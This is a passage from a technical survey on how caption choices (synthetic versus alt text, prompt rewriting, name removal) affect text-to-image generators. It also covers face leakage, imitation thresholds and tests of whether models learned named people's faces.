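The model trained only on long captions scored just 0.17 on the original test but tied for the best score once the prompts were rewritten. Simply repeating each prompt, which adds no information, raised its score to 0.49. Much of the original failure therefore came from the prompts being too short, rather than from limits on what the model could draw.

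These results resolve most of the conflict. A generator needs some short captions in training if it receives prompts as users wrote them, but dense captions work well if software expands every prompt first. Lens normally uses such software, so its developers had good reason to train for long prompts, although their ablation doesn't show how their small models would behave on every kind of short prompt.

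Zeng and colleagues used only long captions for their final model. Their results support keeping some short ones, since the model trained with 60 per cent long captions did as well as the long-only model on rewritten prompts and more than twice as well on the originals. They ran these experiments on one picture collection and one benchmark, and didn't compare the variety of the pictures. A developer who expects some prompts not to be rewritten would probably be safer with a mixture.

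### Rewriting the prompt

OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand prompts for DALL·E 3, instructing it to write descriptions of 15 to 80 words. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a large bird swooping towards a trembling scarecrow in a sunlit field. The expansion adds detail and can also make explicit an unusual relationship that a generator might otherwise reverse.

On DrawBench, rewriting the prompts raised DALL·E 3's share of correct pictures from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent. DALL·E 2 rose only from 49.0 to 52.4 per cent, and Stable Diffusion XL from 46.9 to 51.1. These results are consistent with rewriting mainly helping models that learned from long captions. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged the pictures, but Betker and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those specifying a number of objects. People also preferred DALL·E 3's pictures on this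 set.

The rewriter can be an open model instead of a large commercial one. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a short instruction to write a descriptive paragraph that keeps every item in the original prompt. Lens uses GPT-5.5 by default but can use GPT-OSS, an open language model that already serves as its text encoder, so the rewriting needs no extra graphics memory. Lens's developers also search automatically for instructions that produce prompts the generator handles well.

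For posters, infographics and similar designs, MOSS-Image has GPT-6 look up relevant facts and reference pictures, then write the exact wording and the position of every element in a structured format. The generator can follow these instructions because some of its training captions used the same format.

Rewriting a prompt moves some choices from the generator to the language model. A person who types "a doctor" may get a picture of a grey-haired man in a white coat because the language model added those words. If it adds similar details every time, the pictures will look alike even if the generator is capable of much more variety. Anyone testing what a generator has learned should save the rewritten prompt or switch rewriting off. Otherwise, a name or description that the language model added could be mistaken for something the generator added on its own.

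### How much original text to keep

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of mixtures than OpenAI did, from only original captions to only synthetic ones. They built a captioner from LLaMA-3 and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and used it to write a detailed caption for every picture in DataComp-1B. The new captions averaged 49 words or word fragments, about five times as many as the originals. GPT-4V rated 10,000 examples for fluency and accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. The new captions averaged 4.14, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

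They then trained small generators on different mixtures and used each one to make images from the original MS-COCO captions and from longer versions that their own captioner wrote.

| Original captions in training | FID, original prompts | CLIP score, original prompts | FID, long prompts | CLIP score, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 29.2 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| 20% | 35.8 | 29.8 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
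| 50% | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| 75% | 31.3 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 31.2 |
| 100% | 32.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 29.3 |

Synthetic captions clearly gave better results with long prompts, but this test has the same weakness as OpenAI's because the same captioner wrote both the training text and the prompts. With the original prompts, the CLIP score barely changed, but the FID was five points worse for the model trained only on synthetic captions than for the one trained only on originals.

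No single ratio has become standard. The table shows what text several developers have used or released for training.

| Model or dataset | Original text | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, 2023 | 5% | 95%, mainly long |
| Segalis and colleagues, 2023 | None | Half short, half long |
| *Lens*, 2026 | None | All long |
| *GPIC*, 2026 | None | 1% keywords, 45% short, 45% medium, 9% long |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | None | All long |
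| *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, 2026 | 20% | 80%, split equally between short, medium and long |

The MOSS-Image figures are for its standard captions and apply when a picture has every caption version. Its developers also used structured layout descriptions for some pictures. They kept more original text than OpenAI did and varied the caption length, even though their system also rewrites prompts.

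### Why recognition models need more alt text

A builder who also trains a CLIP model, perhaps to filter the next dataset, needs a different mixture of original and synthetic captions from the one used for the generator. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on the same captions and measured their accuracy on ImageNet. The model trained only on original captions labelled 69.7 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 36.0 per cent for the one trained only on synthetic captions. Including 10 per cent original captions with the synthetic ones raised accuracy to 58.4 per cent.

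In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2025) found an even larger drop. Accuracy was 65.7 per cent with alt text, 49.1 with short synthetic captions and 27.3 with longer descriptive ones. Combining alt text with short synthetic captions gave the best accuracy, 66.6 per cent, and also worked much better than alt text alone for matching pictures with sentences.

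ImageNet requires a model to match a picture with a specific name, such as a breed of dog. Alt text often contains that name, even when the rest of it is useless. A captioner may write "a small brown dog" for dozens of breeds, which is accurate but leaves out the name needed for the test. Lai and colleagues found that alt text mentioned more distinct things than any of their synthetic captions for the same sample of pictures.

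The form of the text also matters, because ImageNet tests usually put the label into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a beagle", while the descriptive captions were 40 to 60 tokens long. To check what the models had learned about images, Lai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their image features. The accuracy gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points, with 75.7 per cent for descriptive captions and 78.3 per cent for alt text. The models trained on descriptions had learned to tell the images apart, but not to match them reliably with short labels.

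A generator has to draw the whole scene, so a caption that describes the background, lighting and positions gives it useful information about almost every part of the picture. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, descriptive captions worked best for diffusion models. Rewriting can also lengthen a generator's prompts to match the captions it was trained on. But it can't teach the model a name that those captions left out, so alt text is still useful for a generator that needs to draw a particular breed, place or person.

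### Errors that pass from captioner to generator

Captioners invent details. OpenAI's captioner often made up the genus and species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was written in the picture. It also invented bird species or left them out. DALL·E 3 was unreliable at generating specific subjects like the plant *Arum dioscoridis*, and Betker and colleagues attribute this to the captions. A generator can't learn what a plant looks like if the captioner mislabels it and gives its name to other plants.

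A synthetic caption with an invented detail can look more convincing than bad alt text. In one example from Segalis and colleagues, the alt text identified a 2013 Ducati Monster motorcycle but went on to mention bedroom furniture. The short synthetic caption, "A green benelli motorcycle", dropped the furniture but replaced Ducati with another manufacturer. A reviewer who doesn't know motorcycles would probably prefer the new caption.

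Spot checks by hand can miss how common incorrect descriptions are. Brack and colleagues found none in the InternVL2 captions they checked, at the settings they used. But Oh and colleagues used judge models to check captions one claim at a time, and the models rejected some claims even in the improved captions.

Lai and colleagues suspect that captioning models invent things partly because developers tune them on text that other models wrote. They therefore started with a million pictures that people had captioned and used software to read any writing in the pictures. They had a language model combine the captions with this text, under strict instructions not to add anything. They tuned the captioning model on the results, then again on more detailed descriptions written by people.

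Some errors in generated images come from details that the captioner describes poorly. OpenAI's captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were, and Betker and colleagues blame its captions for DALL·E 3's unreliable handling of phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". Training on more pictures captioned by the same model wouldn't remove such errors, because the new captions would repeat them.

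Stock phrases are easier to detect. Merchant and colleagues' captions constantly used words such as "camera", "aesthetic" and "perspective", partly because the instructions asked about them, and often repeated information from earlier sentences. Some got stuck in a loop, including one that described sports equipment as "a blue bag" over and over until it ran out of space. Merchant and colleagues found 17,320 defective captions. Rerunning the captioner fixed only 122, so they discarded the other 17,198 pairs. Counting repeated phrases and common openings will find most such captions. If these captions stay in the data, the generator may come to depend on the same phrases in its prompts.

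Recaptioning can also change who appears in generated pictures. Brack and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and used software to classify the people by apparent gender. Before further training, 52 per cent appeared male. Training on the original captions raised this to 62 per cent, and training on dense or random-length synthetic captions raised it to 70 per cent. All three models were trained on the same pictures, in which 68 per cent of the people appeared male.

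The synthetic captions reflected that balance closely. Men accounted for 67 to 68 per cent of their gendered references, compared with 41 per cent in the original captions. More accurate captions therefore produced a model whose output was closer to its training pictures and, in this case, less balanced between men and women. But the caption counts don't fully predict the output. Training on the original captions still increased the share of men, although those captions mentioned men less often than women. For psychologists, men made up less than 30 per cent of the training pictures but about 80 per cent of the generated ones, perhaps because the dataset had few examples.

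A captioner that describes people only by appearance will drop most of their names, including correct ones in the alt text. For example, it may replace a caption that names an actress with one that accurately describes her red dress but omits her name.

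## Keeping, removing or restoring people's and artists' names

"A man in a suit" and a caption that gives the man's name can both be accurate, so builders can't choose between them by checking accuracy and need a separate policy on names. The four main options are to keep the original text, replace names with a general word, let the captioner name the people it recognises, or give the captioner information from the web page.

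Names in captions let users ask for a particular person or an artist's style, which some model builders want and others want to prevent. Leaving names out may also make the same people's faces more common in pictures generated from prompts that name nobody.

Keeping the original text is the simplest option, but it also keeps the many wrong names that Verma and colleagues found.

### Replacing names with a general word

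Google removed proper names when it built CC3M, the dataset that Chen and colleagues later used in their corruption experiments. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) explain that they wanted data for training image-captioning models. Most of the alt texts that passed their filters contained proper names, which they thought would be extremely difficult for a model to learn. When they trained one with the names left in, it described a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards.

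Their software found the names of people, places and organisations in each caption, looked them up in Google's database of facts, and replaced each name with a category. It also removed dates and many locations, and merged repeated words, so that "actor and actor" became "actors". A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in France became "actors attend the premiere at festival". The software replaced artists' names too, so a caption about two works by the sculptor Duncan McKellar became "sculptures by person adorn trees outside the derelict offices". The researchers discarded about a fifth of the captions because they were too short or inconsistent after these changes.

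Google's next dataset, CC12M, kept the names of places and products but not people's names. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) replaced every personal name their software found with a placeholder, to protect the privacy of the people pictured. This changed about a quarter of the captions. The rest of a caption can still identify someone. For example, one caption includes the detail that the unnamed person was the first US president to attend a tournament at a particular sumo arena.

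Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, doubt that masking names fully protects people, because a model could learn to connect a face with the person's films, job, home town or username instead. They also showed that a model can learn to match faces to names from very few pictures. They added pictures of 100 celebrities, with their names, to CC3M, trained CLIP models on the result, and gave each model photographs of a celebrity and a list of 1,000 possible names. With only 10 training pictures per celebrity among 2.8 million, the models picked the right name for about two-thirds of the celebrities. With a single picture per celebrity, one model still picked the right name for about a quarter.

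These were CLIP models, and a generator probably needs more pictures to draw a face than CLIP needs to recognise one. But if name removal misses a few captions, a model may still learn the names from them. A generator that uses CLIP as its text encoder also inherits what CLIP learned about names from its own training data, even if the builder removes every name from the generator's captions.

### How the missing names spread

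Replacing names in CC3M affected many more captions than its own three million, because developers trained captioners on the dataset. One of these captioners, BLIP, wrote new captions for 600 million LAION pictures. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that such captioners learned to write "person" or "city" from datasets in which these words had replaced real names.

Researchers trained models on the same LAION pictures with the original captions, BLIP's captions or a combination of the two. These models take pictures as input and write text, so the results apply only indirectly to image generators. In the examples, models trained on original or combined captions could identify celebrities, artworks and the locations of events, while the model trained on BLIP's captions gave only general descriptions. The researchers don't count how many people each model could name, so the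 examples show what kind of information was lost but not how much.

Researchers asked ChatGPT to combine each original caption with BLIP's, taking real-world details from the original and sentence structure from BLIP's. They used a million of its answers to train an open language model for the same task, then ran that model on about 128 million image-text pairs. The run took about 12 days on 128 graphics processors.

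Combining the captions restores names without checking them against the picture. *Altogether* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the language model receives both captions but not the picture. If the alt text names a film's director and the picture shows its leading actor, the new caption may attach the director's name to an accurate description of the actor. That error would probably be harder to spot than the wrong name in the original alt text.

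### Correcting alt text against the picture

Xu and colleagues trained a captioner that receives both a picture and its alt text. They reasoned that the person who posted a picture often knows details that a hired annotator doesn't, such as the species of a lizard. Their annotators therefore started from the alt text of about 23,000 pictures, removed anything the picture didn't show and added what was missing. A later round of annotation refined the results. The average caption grew from 13 words to 83, and the captioner learned to make the same kind of correction.

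Without alt text, the captioner misidentified the great grey owl in one photograph as a "Northern Saw-whet Owl". It gave the right species when the alt text named the bird. When the researchers supplied the false alt text "a bird and a dog", the caption left out the dog.

They also compared captions for 500 pictures with human-written reference captions. The score below, out of 100, combines how many of the reference's noun phrases appear in the caption with how many of the caption's noun phrases appear in the reference.

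| Caption | Noun-phrase score |
|---|---|
| Original alt text | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, picture only | 5.0 |
| Altogether, picture only | 19.2 |
| Altogether, picture and alt text from a random picture | 18.7 |
| Altogether, picture and its own alt text | 25.2 |

The captioner benefited from the right alt text and lost little when the alt text was random. The comparison with GPT-4o is less fair, because annotators wrote the reference captions by the same method that Xu and colleagues' captioner had learned to imitate. The score also covers all noun phrases, and people's names are only a small part of these. Random alt text is usually easy to reject. The error is much harder to detect when the alt text names a different person of the same age and sex. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even human evaluators struggle to check very specific details.

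The corrected captions recovered only part of the information in alt text. Xu and colleagues trained CLIP models on different captions and averaged their accuracy over 26 recognition tests, many of which require specific names for things. Average accuracy was 44.5 per cent with captions written from the picture alone, 59.3 per cent with the original alt text and 53.8 per cent with corrected captions, which closed about three-fifths of the gap.

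A generator trained on the corrected captions also followed detailed prompts slightly better than one trained mainly on captions written from the picture alone, with a CLIP score of 29.8 versus 29.3. But that experiment used CC12M, in which Google had already replaced personal names with a placeholder, so it provides little evidence about whether corrected captions teach a generator what named people look like.

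### Asking the captioner for names

Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2018 that identifying people should be a separate task that uses information stored with the picture. *Z-Image* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, describes a captioner that works in a similar way. It receives both the picture and metadata (information about the picture), and includes names and other background knowledge in all five kinds of caption it writes, from lists of tags to long descriptions. The developers say that this greatly reduces mistakes in naming public figures, landmarks and events, but they give no error rate.

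They include names because a generator can't reliably work out what an unfamiliar name refers to. One of their examples is "squirrel fish", a Chinese fish dish. A generator that hasn't learned the name may combine a squirrel with a fish. An unfamiliar personal name provides even less information about what to draw.

Microsoft also asks for names in its captioning instructions for Lens. It tells GPT-4.1 to include knowledge of well-known content, such as celebrities, landmarks, fictional characters and popular dishes, instead of giving only a general description. The instructions don't supply the alt text, so GPT-4.1 has to recognise the subject from the picture alone. It may fail to recognise someone, name the wrong person or decline to name anyone. Even if it follows the instructions perfectly, most people who aren't celebrities will remain unnamed, including those correctly named in the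 alt text.

Training a captioner to avoid mistakes may also teach it to leave names out, since an omitted name can't be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives evidence of this trade-off, though not for names specifically. A captioner rewarded according to a single overall quality score made fewer false claims but wrote shorter captions that missed more facts. Results were better when a judge model compared each caption with a reference caption, checked the differences against the picture and counted individual errors. A developer who wants names in captions could count a missing name as an error, but the judge would need metadata or a face match to check the name.

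### How removing names could increase face leakage

The mixture formula predicts that removing someone's name can make their face appear more often for prompts that don't mention them. In the earlier example, 10,000 pictures had the caption "woman in a red dress", and 500 of them showed the same actress. Suppose the dataset holds another 2,500 pictures of her in red dresses, all with her name in the caption, and a captioner changes these captions to "woman in a red dress". Her share of the pictures with that caption rises from 5 per cent to

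(500 + 2,500) / (10,000 + 2,500) = 24 per cent

If the model had learned its data perfectly, about one output in four for that prompt would resemble her, up from one in 20.

This assumes that the new captions are exactly as vague as the old ones. A captioner that described her short dark hair, the satin dress and the photographers behind her would put the pictures in a smaller group. Her pictures might make up a larger share of that group, but fewer prompts would match it.

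The calculation also assumes that no other pictures join the group, but a captioner that removes one woman's name will usually remove everyone's. The table shows the effect of giving the same caption to pictures of other named women in red dresses. The last column treats the 9,500 other women in the original group as unknown.

| Pictures of other named women added | Actress's share | Share showing the actress or one of the added women |
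|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 58% |
| 47,500 | 5% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 92% |

With 47,500 added pictures, the actress is exactly as common as before. Her share rises only if she makes up a larger fraction of the newly unnamed pictures than of the original group. But if many of the added women are also famous, the chance of seeing some famous face rises even when hers becomes less common, and a test that looks for only one person could miss this.

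Guidance could make the change larger. Before the recaptioning, only 500 of the actress's 3,000 pictures had the plain caption, so if her named and unnamed pictures look alike, a picture of her has a one in six chance of having it. If pictures like those of the other women always have it, then in the idealised account raising w from 1 to 3 lowers her share from 5 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. Once all her pictures have the plain caption, guidance no longer lowers her share, which is 24 per cent at either setting.

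Mixing in a little original text would hardly change this. If training uses the original captions 5 per cent of the time, as for DALL·E 3, her share without guidance is about 23 per cent. With 20 per cent original text, as for MOSS-Image, it is about 21 per cent. The model could still learn to connect her name with her face from the occasional captions that name her.

All of this is a prediction and might be wrong. Without a name to connect her pictures, the model may learn her face less well and produce women who only vaguely resemble her. To test the prediction directly, researchers could train two identical generators on the same pictures, one with names in the captions and one without, and count the recognisable faces each produces for prompts that name nobody.

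The available studies test only parts of this prediction. Yu, Sun and colleagues compared captions with and without names, but for models that write text. Hintersdorf and colleagues controlled how many named pictures each person had, but tested only CLIP. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Flux generators are weaker at drawing celebrities and that users suspect recaptioning or name removal, but this is speculation about unpublished training data. It also concerns prompts that contain names, not the prompts without names that the prediction covers.

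### Acting on the pictures instead

A builder who wants to stop a face from appearing can also remove pictures of that person. Searching the captions for the name is the easiest way to find them, but it misses the unnamed pictures, which are the ones that make the face appear when a prompt doesn't name the person. Deleting the actress's 2,500 named pictures would leave the 500 unnamed ones, so her share for "woman in a red dress" would still be 5 per cent without guidance. With guidance at w = 3, her share could rise from 0.15 to 5 per cent, because every remaining picture of her would have the plain caption.

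Removing the unnamed pictures requires face matching across the whole dataset. False matches matter less here than when counting someone's pictures, since wrongly deleting 2,300 of 2.3 billion pictures does little harm, though it could do more if most of them showed people from one demographic group. The builder also loses everything else in the deleted pictures, including other people and unusual settings.

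In a related method, the Z-Image developers use a failed output or its prompt to search the training data for similar pictures, then remove the group responsible for the failure. A builder could try this with a leaked face, but the developers describe it as a general repair method and give no results for faces.

Blurring faces keeps the rest of the picture. CommonPool blurs faces by default, though its software misses many. Blurring affects everyone, so a generator would learn to draw the blur. Captions that mention the blur, like those written for MOSS-Image, might help the generator treat it as optional, but they can't restore the missing faces. Blurring only selected people would preserve the others but require the same face matching as removal.

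A limit on pictures per person would reduce leakage without removing anyone completely. If the builder kept 100 of the actress's unnamed pictures and the 9,500 pictures of other women, her share would fall to about 1 per cent. But the software would have to group every face in the dataset by person, and the generator would be trained on famous people in fewer poses, ages and settings. A limit also might not stop a model from learning a name, given how few pictures CLIP needed.

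Removing duplicates is a weaker substitute, because it deletes copies of one portrait but leaves hundreds of different portraits of the same person. The Z-Image developers also adjust how often training uses different concepts, based on caption tags. This could reduce the influence of a celebrity whose name is among the tags, but it can't single out someone the captions never name. Neither the nine cleaning steps listed for Lens nor the main stages of MONET include face blurring, a limit per person or opt-out handling.

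Opt-outs let people ask a developer to leave their pictures out of training. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3 in 2023, it announced an opt-out for creators that covered the training of future models. The developer loses little data if few people opt out, but the work falls to people who may not know that their pictures are in a dataset. A request that covers one web address also misses copies elsewhere. Photographers often control pictures of other people, so an actress may have no control over most photographs of herself. To honour a request from her, the developer would need reference photographs and would have to search every face in the dataset, which means processing more personal data to remove hers.

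## Testing whether a model knows a named person's face

A builder's policy on names determines what the captions contain, but it doesn't show which faces the finished model can draw. Researchers can test this directly by typing a name, generating several pictures and comparing the faces with photographs of the person. If the training data is public, they can also count the person's pictures and estimate how many a model needs to learn a face.

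### Known faces and invented ones

A generator will draw a face for almost any name, so a convincing portrait doesn't show that it has learned what the person looks like. If the name is unfamiliar, it draws someone of the sex, age and ethnic origin that the name suggests. Alper and colleagues illustrated this with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion from 2023, by blending the faces it generated for each of several names, such as "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir". The individual pictures for a name showed different people, but the blend brought out the features that the model associates with that name.

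The test therefore needs a control, such as an invented name that looks like the real one. "Jolie Fuster" can serve as a control for "Jodie Foster", because the two names suggest a similar kind of person but only one belongs to a famous actress. A tester would then:

1. generate several pictures for a prompt such as "a picture of the person Jodie Foster", starting from different random noise each time;
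2. use software to find each face, straighten it and compute its face embedding;
3. average the similarity between these embeddings and the embedding of a real photograph of her;
4. repeat the process with the invented name and the same photograph.

If the embeddings of the generated faces are e₁ to e_k and the photograph's is r, all scaled to length 1, the average similarity is

s = (e₁ · r + e₂ · r + … + e_k · r) / k

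If the real name scores 0.40 and the invented one 0.05, the model has almost certainly learned her face. If both score 0.15, it is probably drawing the kind of woman that either name suggests.

The invented name used as a control must not be too close to a name the model has learned. The text encoder in early Stable Diffusion models gave "Thandiwe Newton" and "Thandie Newton" a similarity of 0.96, and the model drew the actress's face for the first spelling even though few captions used it. A tester who used one spelling as the control for the other would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the model hadn't learned her face.

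### The imitation threshold

The ideal way to find out how many pictures a generator needs to learn a person's face would be to train many generators from scratch, varying only the number of pictures of that person. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Many Images Does It Take?* that this would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 pictures, even with an efficient search. They instead compared different people within existing models. Their paper is the newest version of the study that found names attached to the wrong pictures in about 40 per cent of cases.

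They used four lists of 400 names each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. With each model, they generated 1,000 images per name, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of" a person or "A painting in the style of" an artist.

They then counted each person's training pictures by searching the captions and using face matching to exclude pictures of anyone else. For artists, they used CLIP to exclude pictures that weren't artworks and a style-embedding model to exclude work by other artists. The style model was about 95 per cent accurate on reference works, but it couldn't tell apart the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi.

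A name's imitation score is the average similarity between the generated images and the ten training pictures most like them. Using only ten avoids penalising a model for learning just one version of a face. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's training pictures show him at various ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the model always generated him as bald and middle-aged, with little or no beard.

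Finally, they sorted the names by number of pictures and looked for the point where the scores jumped. In its simplest form, this kind of change detection tries every possible dividing point j and picks the one that minimises

Σ_{i ≤ j} (s_i − m₁)² + Σ_{i > j} (s_i − m₂)²

Here s_i is the score of the i-th name, and m₁ and m₂ are the average scores before and after the dividing point. The algorithm can find several such points, and the imitation threshold is the first one. The table shows the results in pictures per name.

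| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-5B, English part | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-5B, English part | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions, each using a random subset of the names. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the standard deviation of the individual estimates was 85 pictures for celebrities and 87 for politicians. The study also gives errors of about 3 pictures, but these describe how precisely the average is known after 1,000 repetitions (85 / √1,000 is about 2.7). The standard deviations are a better guide to how far to trust a threshold.

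Verma and colleagues gave an overall range of 200 to 600 pictures in the 2024 version of the study and 200 to 700 in the new version. Their threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 rose from 112, which was below the range they stated, to 304. The model is the same, so the art-style thresholds evidently depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

The counts may also be too low. About 26 per cent of the links no longer worked by the time of the study, and for names with fewer than 100,000 captions the method counts only the pictures still available. If the unavailable pictures were similar, the models' training data contained about a third more pictures of each person than the thresholds suggest.

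Fifteen participants rated generated images of 40 celebrities for similarity to real photographs, and their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the automatic scores. The threshold correctly predicted whether people would recognise the likeness for 82.5 per cent of the celebrities. For art, a single expert rated 20 styles, and the threshold matched the expert's ratings for 95 per cent of them. But these samples included names far above and far below the threshold, which are easy to classify, so the results don't show that the change happens at exactly 300 or 400 pictures.

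### What the threshold assumes

Comparing different people within one model works only if people with the same number of pictures would score about the same. Verma and colleagues tested this by comparing people whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because positive and negative differences cancel. Thandiwe Newton scored 0.26 under her less common spelling, while two celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. If she came between them in the list, the differences would be +0.25 and −0.22, which average only 0.015. The other spelling explains her score, but the average wouldn't have shown that her score was unusual.

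The method also assumes that every picture of a person teaches the model equally well. To test this, the researchers chose five politicians who became well known after the training data was collected. For each one, they drew 400 pictures at random from a larger pool, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on them, and repeated this 20 times. The politicians' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03.

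One random set of 400 pictures is about as useful as another, but that doesn't mean single pictures are equally useful, because random sets that large will contain a similar mixture of good and bad ones. A fairer test would compare 400 close-ups with 400 group photographs, or 400 different pictures with 400 copies of one.

The study's exceptions suggest that the type of picture matters, and in the 2024 version Verma and colleagues conceded that "not all images are created equal". Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 pictures but was alone in only 6 of them, and the model drew her poorly. Sofia Hellqvist was alone in 67 of 1,296. Group pictures could explain about a fifth of the cases in which a person had many pictures but a low score. They may also explain why celebrities had higher thresholds than politicians in all four models. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures,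 politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did.

When a caption gives one name but the picture shows four faces, the model has to infer which face the name belongs to. A model could therefore learn someone's face better from a few hundred clear portraits than from a thousand party photographs.

The most direct check in the newer version also used recent politicians, this time ten, including Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy. The researchers further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50 to 800 pictures of each politician, mixed with random LAION pictures for a total of 10,000.

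| Pictures of the politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Politicians above the threshold in the original model scored 0.26 on average. The new politicians reached that score with 250 pictures, close to the original model's threshold of 234. That threshold came from a single calculation, without averaging over subsets. Verma and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the number of pictures produces the effect, rather than a hidden difference between people.

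The experiment shows that adding pictures of a person improves the likeness. But 250 pictures made up 2.5 per cent of the data in this extra training, while 234 pictures are about one in ten million of LAION's English pairs. Because these proportions are so different, the closeness of 250 and 234 may be partly luck.

The scores also rise gradually, with no jump at 250 pictures. With 100 pictures, the average score was already about 60 per cent of the average at 250. The evidence therefore doesn't support the study's suggestion that a model can't reproduce a person with fewer pictures than the threshold. A builder who limits everyone to 100 pictures would probably weaken the likenesses without preventing all of them. The threshold doesn't apply to methods such as DreamBooth, which users can run on a finished model to teach it a particular person from a few pictures.

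### Recognising a face takes fewer pictures

A model can connect a name with a face well before it can draw that face. In the CC3M experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues, 10 named pictures of a celebrity were often enough for a CLIP model to pick the right name from a list of 1,000. They put each name into 21 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and used up to 30 photographs of each person. For each phrase, the model picked the best-matching name for each photograph, and its most frequent pick was its answer. They counted a person as known if the answer was right for at least one phrase.

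They trained 18 such models on data with between 1 and 75 named pictures of each celebrity, and left out all pictures of another 100 celebrities, who served as a control group. When the data included 75 pictures of each celebrity, the test identified more than 95 per cent of those celebrities as known, and wrongly identified fewer than 2 per cent of the control group as known.

A few dozen pictures were often enough in a much larger dataset too. A CLIP model trained on the 400 million pairs of LAION-400M could match faces to names for about three in five people with 25 to 50 captioned pictures. The early latent diffusion model in the imitation study was trained on the same dataset, but its imitation thresholds were 449 pictures for politicians and 626 for celebrities. The gap may be even larger, because Hintersdorf and colleagues counted every picture captioned with a person's name, even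 if it showed someone else.

Choosing a person's name from a list is easier than drawing their whole face, as a generator must. The model only has to match the photographs to the right name more closely than to 999 others, and a few distinctive features may be enough for that. The two tests also set different standards, since CLIP succeeds if one of 21 phrases gives the correct answer, while the imitation score is an average over all the generated images.

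The false-alarm rate for the LAION models was zero, but it was measured on only eight celebrities, because almost all the others the researchers looked up were already in the dataset. With so few people, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 per cent. The CC3M experiments are more convincing on this point because their control group had 100 people.

### Testing models with secret training data

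*NAMESAKES*, published by Alper and colleagues in June 2026, introduces a test that requires neither access to the training data nor photographs of the person. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders usually can't count the pictures of a person in it, and a private person may not want to upload photographs for a face comparison.

The test used 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from very famous to obscure, with page views as a measure of fame. Each person's name was paired with an altered version, which replaced each part with the most similarly spelled name that began with the same letter. For example, "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes", and "Diana Ross" became "Dyana Rossi". None of the altered names matched any of about 190,000 people with Wikipedia entries.

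The researchers generated four pictures for each real and altered name with each of four models: SDXL, the faster SDXL-Turbo, and two Flux models from 2024. They had a photograph of every person but used it only to check whether the test worked.

The test relies on two measurements. The first is dispersion, which is how much the four faces differ from one another:

δ = (1/k) Σ_i ‖e_i − ē‖²

Here ē is the average of the k embeddings. With four pictures, the dispersion is 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average similarity between pairs of faces. It is 0 for four identical faces and 0.75 for four faces with no resemblance. A model that knows someone should draw roughly the same face each time, so its dispersion should be low.

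Low dispersion isn't enough by itself, because some models draw nearly the same generic face for many names. The second measurement, centroid similarity, therefore compares the average face for a name with the average face for every other name in the dataset and records the closest match. A known person's average face should be unlike the others, while unfamiliar names that suggest similar people should produce similar averages.

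The first column of results in the table shows how much of the variation in similarity to the real photograph the two measurements together predicted. The other columns give the probability that a randomly chosen real name looked more like a known name than a randomly chosen altered name did. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Variation predicted | Real or altered, all names | More famous half | Less famous half |
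|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Less famous people got lower scores, as they should in a good test, since the models have probably never learned most of their faces. The least famous tenth scored 0.41 to 0.56, close to what guessing would give.

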